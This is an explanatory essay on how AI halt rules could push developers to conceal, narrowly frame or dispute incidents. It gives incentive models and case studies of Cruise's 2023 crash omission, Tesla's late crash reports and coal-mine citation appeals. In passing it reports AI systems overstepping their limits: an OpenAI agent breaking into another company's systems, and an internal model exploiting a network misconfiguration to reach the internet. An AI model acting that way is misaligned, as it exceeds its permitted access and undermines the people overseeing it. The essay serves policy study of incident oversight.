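# Why AI developers might conceal, downplay or contest incidents when an incident can trigger a halt

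## Halt rules and the reasons they give a developer to stay silent

A halt rule is a law, a government order or a company's own commitment under which an incident stops or suspends the training, internal use or deployment of an AI system. Most halt rules for AI are still proposals, but regulators have long grounded aircraft types, closed sections of mines and stopped drug trials when something went wrong. An AI system that has just done something dangerous should likewise be stopped until somebody knows why. The problem is that the company that built the system usually learns of the incident first, may be the only party that ever learns of it, and loses the most from a halt.

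An incident is an event in which an AI system, or another regulated product, caused harm or acted outside its permitted bounds. A model that breaks out of its test environment has caused an incident even if it damages nothing. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, and the same breakout may well be a near miss too. A halt rule's trigger is the event or finding that brings the rule into force. Most of the current argument concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

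A developer that wants to avoid a halt can conceal the incident, frame it narrowly or dispute its cause instead of reporting it fully. Concealment means not reporting the incident, or leaving out facts that the recipient needs to judge it. Narrow framing means describing the incident truthfully, but so that it falls below a threshold or looks less serious. For example, "a test run reached an outside server" and "the model escaped" can both be true of one event. In a causation dispute, the parties disagree over whether the product caused the harm, rather than a user, an operator or some other outside factor. AI leaves a lot of room for such disputes. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks how to tell a problem in the underlying model from a mistake by the company deploying it, and has no ready answer. A developer can frame an incident narrowly or dispute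 its cause in good faith, which is partly why both are hard to police.

### Which halt powers exist

The clearest power already in law belongs to the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes how they escalate. The office can demand documents from a developer and, if those do not suffice, evaluate the model itself, with access to source code. If it finds noncompliance or a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to take measures, the most extreme of which are restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it. Before requiring measures, the office may open a "structured dialogue", and if the developer offers commitments that deal with the risk, the Commission can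 make them binding and close the matter. Developers also face fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, in The Next Web, reports that the unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff when the powers began. It also quotes Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead on AI, as saying that Brussels learned "from a corporate blog" that an OpenAI agent had broken into another company's systems that July.

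The United States has no comparable statute, but its government has already forced AI models offline. In June 2026 Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down its Fable 5 and Mythos models after Amazon warned officials of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that could expose Fable's hacking abilities. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) traces the warning to a conversation with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. The government then imposed export controls so strict that Anthropic took both models offline. Nobody had written down beforehand what evidence would justify such a step or who should take it.

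Several proposals would put something firmer in place:

- California. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, alongside wider incident reporting and independent testing, as Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026) reports. Officials could use the power on systems "they deem dangerous", in the wording of Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).
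- The SAFE AI Act. A day later three members of the US House, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline of a federal bill with incident reporting, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The quoted words come from a press release, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The sponsors were still working on the bill's text.
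- Dario Amodei's proposal. In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive wanted unsafe releases "blocked or reversed", as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. The November version goes further. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei as wanting government to be able to block "internal frontier training/deployments" as well, under a well-defined administrative process. It is not a call for a general pause, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls "both infeasible and undesirable".

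Two other measures are related, but neither is a halt power. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would require developers of models costing $100 million or more to train to keep the technical means of throttling or shutting them down. Somebody else would still need the authority to order a shutdown. The accord that six AI companies signed with President Trump in September covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Companies also sometimes halt their own work. Lorica notes that OpenAI paused some training in September after an internal model exploited a network misconfiguration and gained limited access to the internet.

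Every government power on this list is discretionary, meaning an official looks at the facts and decides whether to use it. With an automatic trigger, a rule defines an event in advance and the halt follows if that event happens, regardless of anyone's judgment. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that "emergency" in California and "serious and immediate danger" in Congress are standards of judgment rather than measurements. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) argues that kill-switch bills in general are similarly unclear about who orders a shutdown, what it shuts off and when it is justified.

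Discretionary and automatic halt rules each have drawbacks for reporting. If an official decides whether to order a halt, the developer cannot tell whether an honest report will lead to one, so it has a strong reason to try to influence how the official sees the event. If the halt is automatic, the official's view matters little, and the developer will instead argue that the event falls outside the rule's definition or that the model did not cause it. An automatic trigger also makes a halt almost certain once the developer files a qualifying report, which gives it more reason not to file.

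### When reporting pays

How strongly a halt rule discourages disclosure depends first on what the developer would lose in a halt. It would lose revenue, but for a frontier developer the lost time may matter more. In late 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, voluntarily and with no incident prompting the decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" when the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart.

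Take a developer that knows of an incident nobody else has noticed, and suppose it cares only about money. Four quantities settle what it does:

- H is the cost of a halt to the developer.
- q is the chance that an incident, once known to the regulator, leads to a halt.
- p is the chance that a hidden incident comes out anyway.
- F is the penalty for having hidden it.

If the developer reports, it expects to lose qH. If it stays silent it loses nothing unless the incident comes out, and then it faces the same risk of a halt plus the penalty, so silence costs p(qH + F) on average. Reporting is the cheaper course when qH is less than p(qH + F), which rearranges to

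F > qH(1 − p)/p

The following figures are illustrative but not unrealistic for a company of this size. Suppose a halt costs $1 billion, a known incident leads to a halt half the time, and a hidden incident surfaces one time in five. Reporting then costs $500 million on average, while silence costs $100 million plus a fifth of the penalty. Reporting costs less only if the penalty exceeds $2 billion. With an automatic trigger, where q is 1, the penalty has to exceed $4 billion.

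A fine of $1 million, roughly the scale of the penalties in American state laws for failing to report, makes almost no difference to this calculation. For such a fine to work, the probability of discovery, p, would have to exceed qH/(qH + F), which is 500/501 or about 99.8 percent, and a regulator that likely to discover an incident would hardly need the report.

A large enough F deters silence, but a developer can also avoid a full report by filing a narrowly framed one. Suppose narrow framing cuts the chance of a halt from 50 percent to 5 percent, but the fuller story still comes out one time in five and raises the chance back to 50 percent. The developer pays no penalty, because what it filed was true. Its expected cost is 0.8 × $50 million plus 0.2 × $500 million, or $140 million.

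| Penalty for silence (F) | Full report | Narrow report | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $500 million | $140 million | $100.2 million |
| $500 million | $500 million | $140 million | $200 million |
| $3 billion | $500 million | $140 million | $700 million |

In this table, a full report is never the best option for the developer. A heavier penalty for silence moves the developer from silence to a thin report. To get a full report, the rules must also specify what a report has to contain, so that a thin one counts as concealment and carries the penalty.

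The other approach is to make reporting cheaper. A safe harbour promises a reduced penalty, or none, to those who report promptly and fully. If it forgives only fines, reporting still costs $500 million, because the halt accounts for all of that cost. Suppose instead that a prompt report cuts the expected cost of the halt to a tenth, or $50 million. Silence has an expected cost of $100 million even without a penalty, so the developer reports even when F is zero. In general, with no penalty for silence, reporting pays whenever the fraction of the halt cost that remains is smaller than p. If a report only halves the expected cost, F must still exceed $750 million for reporting to pay.

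Lowering a halt's expected cost to the developer also weakens the halt. To cut that cost to a tenth, the regulator has to order halts a tenth as often after a report, make them a tenth as long, or let most of the developer's work continue. If the halt was meant to keep a dangerous system off until engineers found the fault, the system will sometimes run with the fault still in it.

The model leaves out reputation. A company caught hiding an incident loses customers and credibility, and for some companies that loss may be far larger than any fine. But a full report also damages reputation, so reputational concerns can favor either disclosure or concealment. The model also treats p as a fixed number, when it depends on how many people know. If twenty employees know of an incident and each has an independent 5 percent chance of telling someone outside, the chance that it comes out is about 64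 percent, and the penalty needed falls from $2 billion to about $280 million. (Colleagues' choices are rarely independent, so 64 percent is a high estimate.) Rivals and victims may also disclose the incident before the developer does. Amazon, which builds its own models, was the source of the warning about Fable, and a company whose systems an AI agent has broken into has no reason to keep the developer's secret.

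The value of p therefore varies widely between incidents. It is high when someone outside the company is harmed, and low when a model misbehaves on an internal server and only a few engineers see it. The halt powers under discussion increasingly cover internal training and use, where a developer can most safely stay silent.

Lastly, the developer in the model does not care about the danger itself. Real developers employ people who joined to prevent this kind of event, and OpenAI's September pause shows that a company will sometimes halt without a regulator's order. It is hard to say how far this holds when a halt costs a billion dollars.

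### Cheaper confession, and the firm that does not look

The argument for leniency toward those who self-report is much older than the AI debate. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) models an authority that examines each person with probability p and fines those who have committed a harmful act an amount s, so anyone who commits the act expects to pay ps. Suppose the authority also offers a smaller, certain fine r to anyone who confesses, with no examination. The guilty confess if r is no greater than ps. If r is equal to ps or just below it, deterrence is unchanged, and the authority saves the expense of examining those who confess. With a one-in-five chance of detection and a fine of $100 million, a firm that confessed would pay $20 million. The argument also covers accidents. One of the paper's examples is a firm that takes precautions against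 discharging a pollutant and reports the discharges that happen anyway.

On this reasoning, the regulator in the worked example need only cut the cost of a halt to just under a fifth, not to a tenth. But Kaplow and Shavell assume that the sanction is money, which society can collect or forgive at no cost. A halt punishes the developer only as a side effect of its main purpose, which is to prevent a second incident. When a regulator forgives four fifths of a halt, the public again bears four fifths of that risk. So a safe harbour for AI incidents exposes the public to a risk that the 1994 result does not include.

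The result also depends on inspection. The fine for confessing can be no higher than ps, so it has to fall towards zero as the chance of detection does, and an authority that never inspects cannot fine those who confess at all. Some authorities also cannot set fines precisely enough to make everyone tell the truth. A later paper, *Penalizing Lies and Optimal Monitoring* (2019), considers that case and finds that self-reports can still help, provided the authority punishes the lies it detects.

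All of this assumes that the developer knows about the incident. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, ask whether a firm will try to find out. In their model, a firm does not know how much harm its product will cause but can pay to learn this. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes good news and withholds bad news. Consumers are only somewhat suspicious of a silent firm, because they cannot tell whether it is hiding a result or never ran the test. If disclosure is compulsory, the firm must publish bad news too, so the test is worth less to it and fewer firms run it. A disclosure duty therefore makes firms reveal more of what they know but also leads them to learn less, and either effect can be larger.

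The result still holds under a negligence rule, where a firm pays only if it took too little care. But under strict liability, where the firm compensates every victim regardless of care, the two disclosure regimes are equivalent, because consumers who will be fully compensated don't need to know the risk.

Polinsky and Shavell modeled consumer demand and did not include halts. Adding a halt should make the problem worse, because a bad finding could then lose the firm its right to operate as well as some of its sales. It would also break the equivalence under strict liability, since the finding itself would cause a loss. An AI developer searches for risks by, for example, monitoring what agents do during training, keeping the logs and paying people to read them. It can cut back on any of these without hiding an incident, so a penalty for concealment would not apply.

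Polinsky and Shavell say compulsory disclosure would be the better rule if the government could perfectly regulate the search for information, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do this. American rules, for example, require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but no heavier one, and mattress makers to test for resistance to flame but not for the toxicity of the smoke. A reporting duty without a testing duty would be worrying, but the AI proposals at least include both. California's recommendations combine wider incident reporting with independent testing at every stage of training and deployment, and Amodei wants mandatory outside testing along with disclosure of serious incidents.

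### What delay is worth

Once a regulator knows of an incident, the developer can still contest it by arguing that the event falls short of the trigger or that a customer's configuration caused the harm. In Stanton's account, Amodei's disclosure duty would cover serious incidents "attributed to" a model, so a company's lawyers could dispute whether the model was responsible.

A challenge can be worth bringing even when the developer expects to lose it. Say that each week of postponement is worth v to the developer, that the dispute lasts D weeks, that the challenge succeeds with probability w and that the legal fees are L. If the halt waits for the outcome, contesting pays when

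vD + wH > L

If v is $20 million, a ten-week dispute is worth $200 million to the developer, far more than $5 million in fees, even if w is zero. Delay is valuable because a frontier model earns most of its money, and helps most in building the next model, in the few months before a rival overtakes it. A halt that comes after the developer has moved on to a successor costs it very little. American coal operators make a similar calculation when they contest citations that count towards a shutdown.

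A developer's incentive to dispute an incident depends on whether the halt waits for the dispute to end. If the halt takes effect immediately, the term vD drops out, and every further week of dispute costs the developer money. The developer then has a motive to settle the facts quickly, perhaps by conceding some of them. The drawback is that a mistaken halt also takes effect immediately, and in an industry with leads of a few months, a developer that wins its case in the tenth week may have gained very little. Amodei asks for a defined process to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", an understandable concern after the 90 minutes in June. But each hearing the process adds before a halt takes effect also increases D.

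## Cruise, 2023: a robotaxi company leaves out part of a crash

In October 2023 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, to take its driverless cars off the state's roads. Three weeks earlier, one of them had dragged a pedestrian under it. The DMV cited the car's behavior and Cruise's failure to tell the department about the dragging. Most of what outsiders know about those three weeks comes from a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise (2024) released the following January. The firm went through more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. Its clients were Cruise and General Motors, and it did not interview any regulators.

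### The crash and the night after it

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the light at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, which braked hard, ran over her and stopped. The Cruise car's software then mistook the collision for a side impact and tried to pull out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet at around 7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries, and the Nissan's driver fled.

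Cruise could fairly deny causing the first part of this crash but not the second. Early news reports blamed the robotaxi for the whole crash, partly because the fire department's statement did not mention the Nissan. Within minutes, Cruise had a 14-second video showing the Nissan hitting the woman, and its executives spent the night trying to correct the story. "We are under siege," one wrote to another. At the time, Cruise wanted to expand in San Francisco and was expecting the DMV's director at its offices the next morning to discuss a larger fleet.

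Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any executive knew of the dragging that night, although a contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood on the street. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted on the company's internal chat that the car had moved after the impact, apparently with the woman beneath it. More than 100 people discussed this at a 6 a.m. crisis meeting, and the senior leaders discussed it at 6:45. By then Cruise also had the full 45-second recording from nine cameras, which showed the dragging.

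### What Cruise told the press and the regulators

The leaders decided to leave their public statement as it was. One employee described them as leaning towards not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner". Press staff kept showing reporters a clip that ended at the moment of impact, and into the afternoon they kept saying that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The staff who drafted that sentence around midnight did not know it was false, but senior members of the press team knew by breakfast. CNBC and ABC News published versions of the claim. The public learned of the dragging on 6 October, when Forbes reported it based on a local politician's account.

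For regulators the plan was different. Cruise would play the full video, let it "speak for itself" and answer whatever questions followed.

The first federal briefing was with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the road safety regulator, at 10:30 a.m. on 3 October. According to notes from the preparatory meeting, a senior Cruise lawyer considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". But nobody mentioned the dragging at the briefing, and the video kept cutting out because the engineer playing it had a poor internet connection at home. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 p.m. About an hour later, it filed the written crash report required by federal rules, without mentioning the dragging. The paralegal who drafted the report said he did not know about the dragging. He had sent the draft for approval to two lawyers who had attended the morning's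 briefing. The phrase "launching the pedestrian" was changed to "deflecting the pedestrian", but nobody raised the omission of the dragging.

The DMV's briefing began at 11:30 a.m., and the two sides still disagree about what happened in it. DMV officials said the video they saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present remembered playing the full video, with some freezing, but one agreed with the DMV. A forensic search of the engineer's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played, or tried to play, the full video, but called the debate "beside the point" because no one from Cruise had told the DMV in words that the car had dragged anybody. That seems right, because a regulator should not have to spot the most important fact about a crash in one pane of a nine-pane video.

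What officials learned depended heavily on the connection. At a later meeting, at 3:30 p.m. the same day, the engineer played the video without trouble to San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials. They asked to see it again, noticed the second movement and asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath. Cruise's staff confirmed that it was.

A Cruise employee phoned the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxis to carry passengers, and followed talking points that omitted the dragging. He says he offered to show the video to the commission's analyst and she declined, but she has sworn that he made no such offer. The commission did not receive the video until 19 October, with a written account that mentioned an attempt to pull over but not the woman under the car.

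Meanwhile the DMV had heard about the dragging from another government agency. On 10 October it asked Cruise for a long recording from all nine cameras. Three days later Cruise showed the DMV a compilation from six cameras, without the lower front views that most clearly showed the impact and what followed. DMV officials objected, and Cruise uploaded the full 45-second video that day. At a meeting on 16 October, one DMV official told Cruise that the company had misled them.

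On the morning of 24 October, Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, phoned the DMV's director in what he later called a "Hail Mary", hoping to "buy us more time". The DMV suspended the permit that morning, effective immediately. Cruise could no longer delay the suspension, and it quickly changed course. It hired Quinn Emanuel the next day, paused its driverless cars in every city within days, and then recalled all 950 of its driving systems.

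### Deliberate concealment or poor judgment

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators and a fixation on correcting the media account, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. Its best argument is that Cruise gave NHTSA the full video within hours and showed it to three city agencies, and that anyone planning to hide the dragging from the DMV would have known that those agencies talk to each other.

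Other evidence in the same review is harder to explain as carelessness. After the NHTSA briefing, someone at Cruise edited the talking points to mark the question about the second movement "[Not discussed]". One of the lawyers wrote to a colleague that the video had cut out too early and that NHTSA would probably have questions once it saw the rest. Employees gave secondhand accounts of a participant in the DMV meeting being relieved and saying something like "we dodged a bullet". In its ten-day follow-up report, Cruise told NHTSA there were no updates, after a paralegal misread a colleague's message and filed the report without review. On 1 November, a company lawyer was still arguing that the next report did not have to mention the dragging either, since a separate recall filing would. Cruise included it two days later, after General Motors had pressed for it.

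In November 2024, Cruise admitted to more than its reviewers had found. It accepted a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. The charge concerned the written report, so a bad connection could not explain what was left out. A company may admit to something to avoid a trial, but Quinn Emanuel's findings also had limits. They were provisional and relied heavily on what Cruise's employees remembered.

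On this evidence, Cruise deliberately kept the dragging from the press. There is little sign that it planned before the first briefings to keep it from regulators too, and the first omission came from bad judgment. Afterwards, though, several people knew or suspected that regulators had missed the dragging, and nobody corrected the record. Incomplete reporting may also have been a habit. When Cruise reviewed its earlier crash reports to NHTSA, it found four more that needed further detail about the incident and what its driving system had done, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

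### The fines and the cost of stopping

Three authorities fined Cruise for what it had left out.

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| Department of Justice | November 2024 | $500,000 |

The commission fined Cruise the legal maximum, $7,500 for each of the 15 days it withheld information, as Kachwala and Shepardson (2024) reported. Cruise had first offered $75,000. The commission also turned down calls for an independent investigation, according to SFist (2024). NHTSA's *Consent Order* added two years of extra reporting and regular meetings, and the Justice Department agreed to defer prosecution for three years if Cruise kept to the agreement's terms. Cruise also paid the injured woman a settlement of at least $8 million, but as compensation for the crash, not as a penalty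 for the omission.

The fines come to about $2.1 million. Cruise did not publish the shutdown's total cost, but the shutdown idled its driverless fleet everywhere, and in December 2023 the company cut 24 percent of its staff. Eleven employees who had been involved in briefing regulators left. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business. The suspension was not the only cause, because robotaxis were expensive to scale up and Cruise had strong competitors.

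Suppose the shutdown cost $100 million, which is probably far too low, and that the DMV was certain to order it once it knew of the dragging. Under the earlier reporting condition, with fines of $2.1 million, a full report is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above about 98 percent. It probably was that high, since more than 100 employees knew by breakfast, NHTSA had the video by early afternoon, and city officials had watched it before the end of the day. On financial grounds alone, Cruise should have told every regulator everything, which is another reason to doubt that anyone planned a cover-up.

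The condition also assumes that a regulator is as likely to order a halt after a frank report as after discovering an omission. The omission probably made a halt more likely in this case. Call the chance of a suspension q₁ after a frank report and q₂ after a discovered omission. Even with no fines at all, reporting then pays whenever

p > q₁/q₂

where p is again the chance of discovery. If a frank report would have led to a suspension half the time, and a discovered omission made one certain, reporting pays once the chance of discovery passes 50 percent. A regulator's anger can therefore do much more than its fines, provided that companies believe frankness would have earned them better treatment.

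### Did the DMV punish the crash or the omission?

The DMV's order supports either reading. Its first ground was that the car's behavior raised doubts about whether Cruise's vehicles could respond safely to incidents involving pedestrians. Its second was that Cruise's silence had made it harder for the department to judge the vehicles' safety. The DMV told Cruise to provide eight things before it would consider lifting the suspension. Five were about the fault and the company's safety procedures, and three were about disclosure.

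Cruise told NHTSA in its recall filing that a fault could make the cars try to pull over after hitting a person low on the ground. Engineers had seen the danger on 3 October, when safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Vogt and the chief operating officer decided that the data did not justify grounding the cars, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case". The cars kept driving with the fault for another three weeks.

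The timing suggests that the DMV suspended Cruise more for the omission than for the car's behavior. It had the full video on 13 October and let the fleet run until the 24th. Eleven days was a long time to wait if the car's behavior alone required an immediate suspension, although the department may have needed that time to investigate. The day before the suspension, a political consultant told Cruise that the DMV was angry because it did not believe it had seen the whole video.

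Other developers could draw opposite lessons. If the crash alone would have stopped the fleet, a frank report on 3 October would only have brought the halt forward by three weeks, and a company in the same position might prefer to stay silent and hope to avoid a halt. If the DMV acted only because of the omission, frankness might have kept the cars on the road. Because the DMV cited both in one order, nobody outside the department can tell how much each counted. The DMV would have been clearer if it had suspended the permit until Cruise proved that its fix worked, and penalized the omission separately. In November 2023 Cruise said it had software that would have kept the car stationary, but the following June, as Kachwala and Shepardson noted, the company still could not carry passengers in driverless cars in California.

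### The federal reporting order and Tesla's late reports

NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in June 2021, required the report that Cruise admitted falsifying. The order covers named companies that make or operate automated driving systems, and makers of cars with "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human remains responsible. In October 2023, a company had to report a crash like Cruise's within one day of learning of it. It then had to update the report on the tenth day, and again the month after learning anything materially new. NHTSA's form includes a request for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but some Cruise employees had read the form as covering only the collision.

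The order does not itself stop any vehicle, but a report can lead to an investigation and then a recall. Cruise's staff understood this, and when NHTSA told them it would open an investigation, they prepared to complain that such investigations were "punitive means to gather information". NHTSA had learned of two of the four incidents it cited from social media, not from Cruise.

NHTSA kept the order but eased it from 16 June 2025. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* describes speculation earlier that year that the new administration would repeal it. Companies now have five days to report instead of one, according to Mondaq, and the Automotive Service Association notes that they no longer have to report some crashes with less than $1,000 of damage. They also don't have to report a crash that another company has already reported, according to FleetOwner's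 *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). This saves paperwork but removes a second account that NHTSA could have compared with the first. Consumer Reports (2025) welcomed the order's survival but complained that the changes did little about underreporting. The 2025 version was still in force when NHTSA described it in a 2026 paperwork filing.

Two months after the changes took effect, NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry into Tesla. The company had submitted numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, though most were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Many arrived in a single batch. Tesla attributed the delay to a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA was still gathering evidence on 10 October 2025, when it sent Tesla *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

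Tesla's explanation may well be true, and NHTSA did not accuse the company in its notice of holding reports back. But a regulator that receives a report months late cannot order a timely halt, whatever the reason for the delay. The reporting deadline also runs from the day the company receives notice of a crash, so a company whose systems are slow to pass on crash data gets more time than one whose systems work well. NHTSA has to ask Tesla when it received that notice.

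## American coal mines: contesting citations to avoid a shutdown

Reporting an incident late can delay a halt because the regulator doesn't yet know about the incident. Under the regulations in force from 1990 to 2013, American coal operators could delay a halt even after federal inspectors had recorded a hazard, just by appealing the citation.

### The pattern-of-violations rule

Congress wrote the rule into the Mine Act of 1977, after two explosions at the Scotia mine in Kentucky killed 23 miners and three inspectors. Scotia's operator used to fix violations when inspectors cited them and then let the same ones recur. The Act therefore allows the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal regulator, to respond to a run of serious violations with repeated halts. It works like this:

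1. An inspector marks a violation as "significant and substantial" if it contributes to a hazard that is reasonably likely to cause a reasonably serious injury or illness, as Claims Journal's *MSHA to Publish Pattern of Violations Final Rule* (2013) puts it. These are the serious violations.
2. MSHA reviews every mine's record at least once a year. If the serious violations form a pattern, it sends the operator a notice. The Act does not define a pattern and leaves the criteria to the Secretary of Labor.
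3. If an inspector finds another serious violation within 90 days, MSHA orders everyone out of the affected area, except the people fixing the hazard, until they have fixed it.
4. After that, each further serious violation brings another withdrawal order.
5. The mine leaves pattern status when an inspection of the whole mine finds no serious violations, or if 90 days pass after the notice without a withdrawal order.

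Underground coal mines have difficulty getting out of pattern status. According to MSHA's *Pattern of Violations* (2013), the text of the later reform, only 24 percent of regular inspections at underground coal mines between January 2010 and March 2012 found no serious violations. Inspectors make at least four full inspections a year, so at that rate a typical mine would wait about a year for a clean one, and a mine with a pattern is presumably worse than typical. Commenters on the reform estimated that a shutdown costs a large mine $14,000 to $44,000 an hour. MSHA estimated that an average underground coal mine in pattern status would lose five days of production, or $755,000.

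### What an appeal was worth

MSHA took nearly 13 years to write regulations for the rule. Its 1990 regulations added two conditions that the Act did not require. MSHA would count only citations that had become final, and it would first warn the operator of a "potential" pattern and allow time to improve. Some commenters predicted that the first condition would lead operators to challenge every serious citation. MSHA kept that condition, arguing that operators needed clear notice of which citations would count.

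An operator can contest a citation before the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission, an independent body that works much like a court. The citation is not final until the case ends. Joseph Main, who ran MSHA from late 2009, told the Senate in April 2010 that contesting a violation kept it out of MSHA's count for about 500 days on average, even if the violation was obvious (Main 2010, *Statement of Joseph A. Main*). In the earlier model of a dispute, the delay D was therefore about 70 weeks, and the operator gained from it whether or not it won.

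Mine operators contested many more citations after 2006, when fatal accidents at three mines led Congress and the Mine Safety and Health Administration to raise penalties. The figures come from the February 2010 *Statement of Joseph A. Main*.

| Year | Violations cited | Share contested | Penalties proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 128,000 | 6% | $24.9 million |
| 2006 | 140,000 | 7% | $35.1 million |
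| 2007 | 145,000 | 15% | $74.5 million |
| 2008 | 174,000 | 24% | $194.2 million |
| 2009 | 175,000 | 27% | $141.2 million |

The commission's backlog grew from 2,100 cases in 2006 to about 16,000 in February 2010, according to Hare (2010), a member of the House committee that examined the problem. Contested cases that ended in 2006 took an average of 374 days from the citation, and those that ended in 2009 took 587. Each new contest added to the delay, which made contesting more valuable to mine operators.

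It is hard to tell how many operators were trying to avoid pattern status and how many objected to larger fines. In 2009 the average proposed penalty was about $2,000 for a contested violation and less than $400 for an uncontested one, but serious violations carry higher fines and also count towards a pattern, so the difference fits either motive. The timing also fits both, because MSHA's higher penalties took effect in spring 2007 and it sent its first pattern warnings under a new scoring system that June. In February 2010 Main said only that some operators "may be" contesting citations for the delay. By April he was calling it "a popular tactic" among mines with troubling safety records, though he did not say how many used it.

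The rule hardly ever led to a halt. By 2010 MSHA had issued one pattern notice in 32 years, in 2008, and it never enforced that one because the commission modified some of the citations behind it. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010) reports that MSHA's computer program flagged mines 89 times between 2007 and 2009, and that the agency sent 68 warning letters. After the improvement period, its district managers recommended pattern notices for nine mines. Six of the nine avoided a notice because the commission, in three cases, or the department's own lawyers, in the other three, had downgraded their citations. The lawyers expected the operators to challenge the citations and doubted that some would hold up.

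Besides appeals, the auditors blamed this record on weak leadership under several administrations. They also found that MSHA had dropped ten coal mines from its warning lists because it lacked the staff to monitor them. The warnings did some good. Of the mines that got one and stayed open, 94 percent cut their rate of serious violations by at least 30 percent, one of the two targets that would spare them a notice. But about a fifth of the warned mines worsened enough within roughly two years to qualify for a second warning.

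### Upper Big Branch

Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia avoided pattern-of-violations status by improving briefly and by contesting its citations. MSHA warned the mine of a potential pattern in December 2007. The mine then cut its serious violations by more than 30 percent and avoided the status, although it still had more than the national average. From 2007 to 2009 it contested 77 percent of its serious violations.

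In 2009 inspectors issued 515 citations and orders at the mine. Of these, 48 were withdrawal orders for repeated violations that the operator knew or should have known about, nearly 19 times the national rate. MSHA stopped work in parts of the mine with these orders, but each time work could resume once the operator had fixed the hazard.

That October, a programming error left Upper Big Branch off the list of mines due for a warning. The error probably mattered less than it first appeared. Main testified that the mine would not have been in pattern status the following April anyway, because its serious violations fell by nearly 65 percent between October and December, far more than the drop required of a warned mine. MSHA might have acted earlier if it had been able to count contested citations, but under the 1990 regulations another brief improvement would have been enough to avoid a notice.

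On 5 April 2010 methane ignited at a coal-cutting machine that had worn bits and missing water sprays. Coal dust that the company had allowed to build up then carried the explosion through the mine, killing 29 people. It was the country's worst coal mine disaster in 40 years. An inspector had collected dust samples on 15 March to check whether the mine was controlling this danger, but MSHA's laboratory didn't finish testing them until 7 April, two days after the explosion.

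Massey had also been hiding hazards. The law requires an operator to examine the mine regularly and record every hazard in a book that inspectors and miners can read. MSHA investigators found that Massey kept a second set of books, for production and maintenance, and recorded some hazards only there. Some of these matched conditions at the time of the explosion, including the removal of water sprays from the cutting machine. Miners said managers pressed them not to write hazards in the official book. Keeping extra books is legal, an MSHA official said at a briefing covered in Safety+Health's *MSHA: UBB had two sets of books*, but leaving hazards out of the official book is an offence. The official named three dates on which Massey had left them out.

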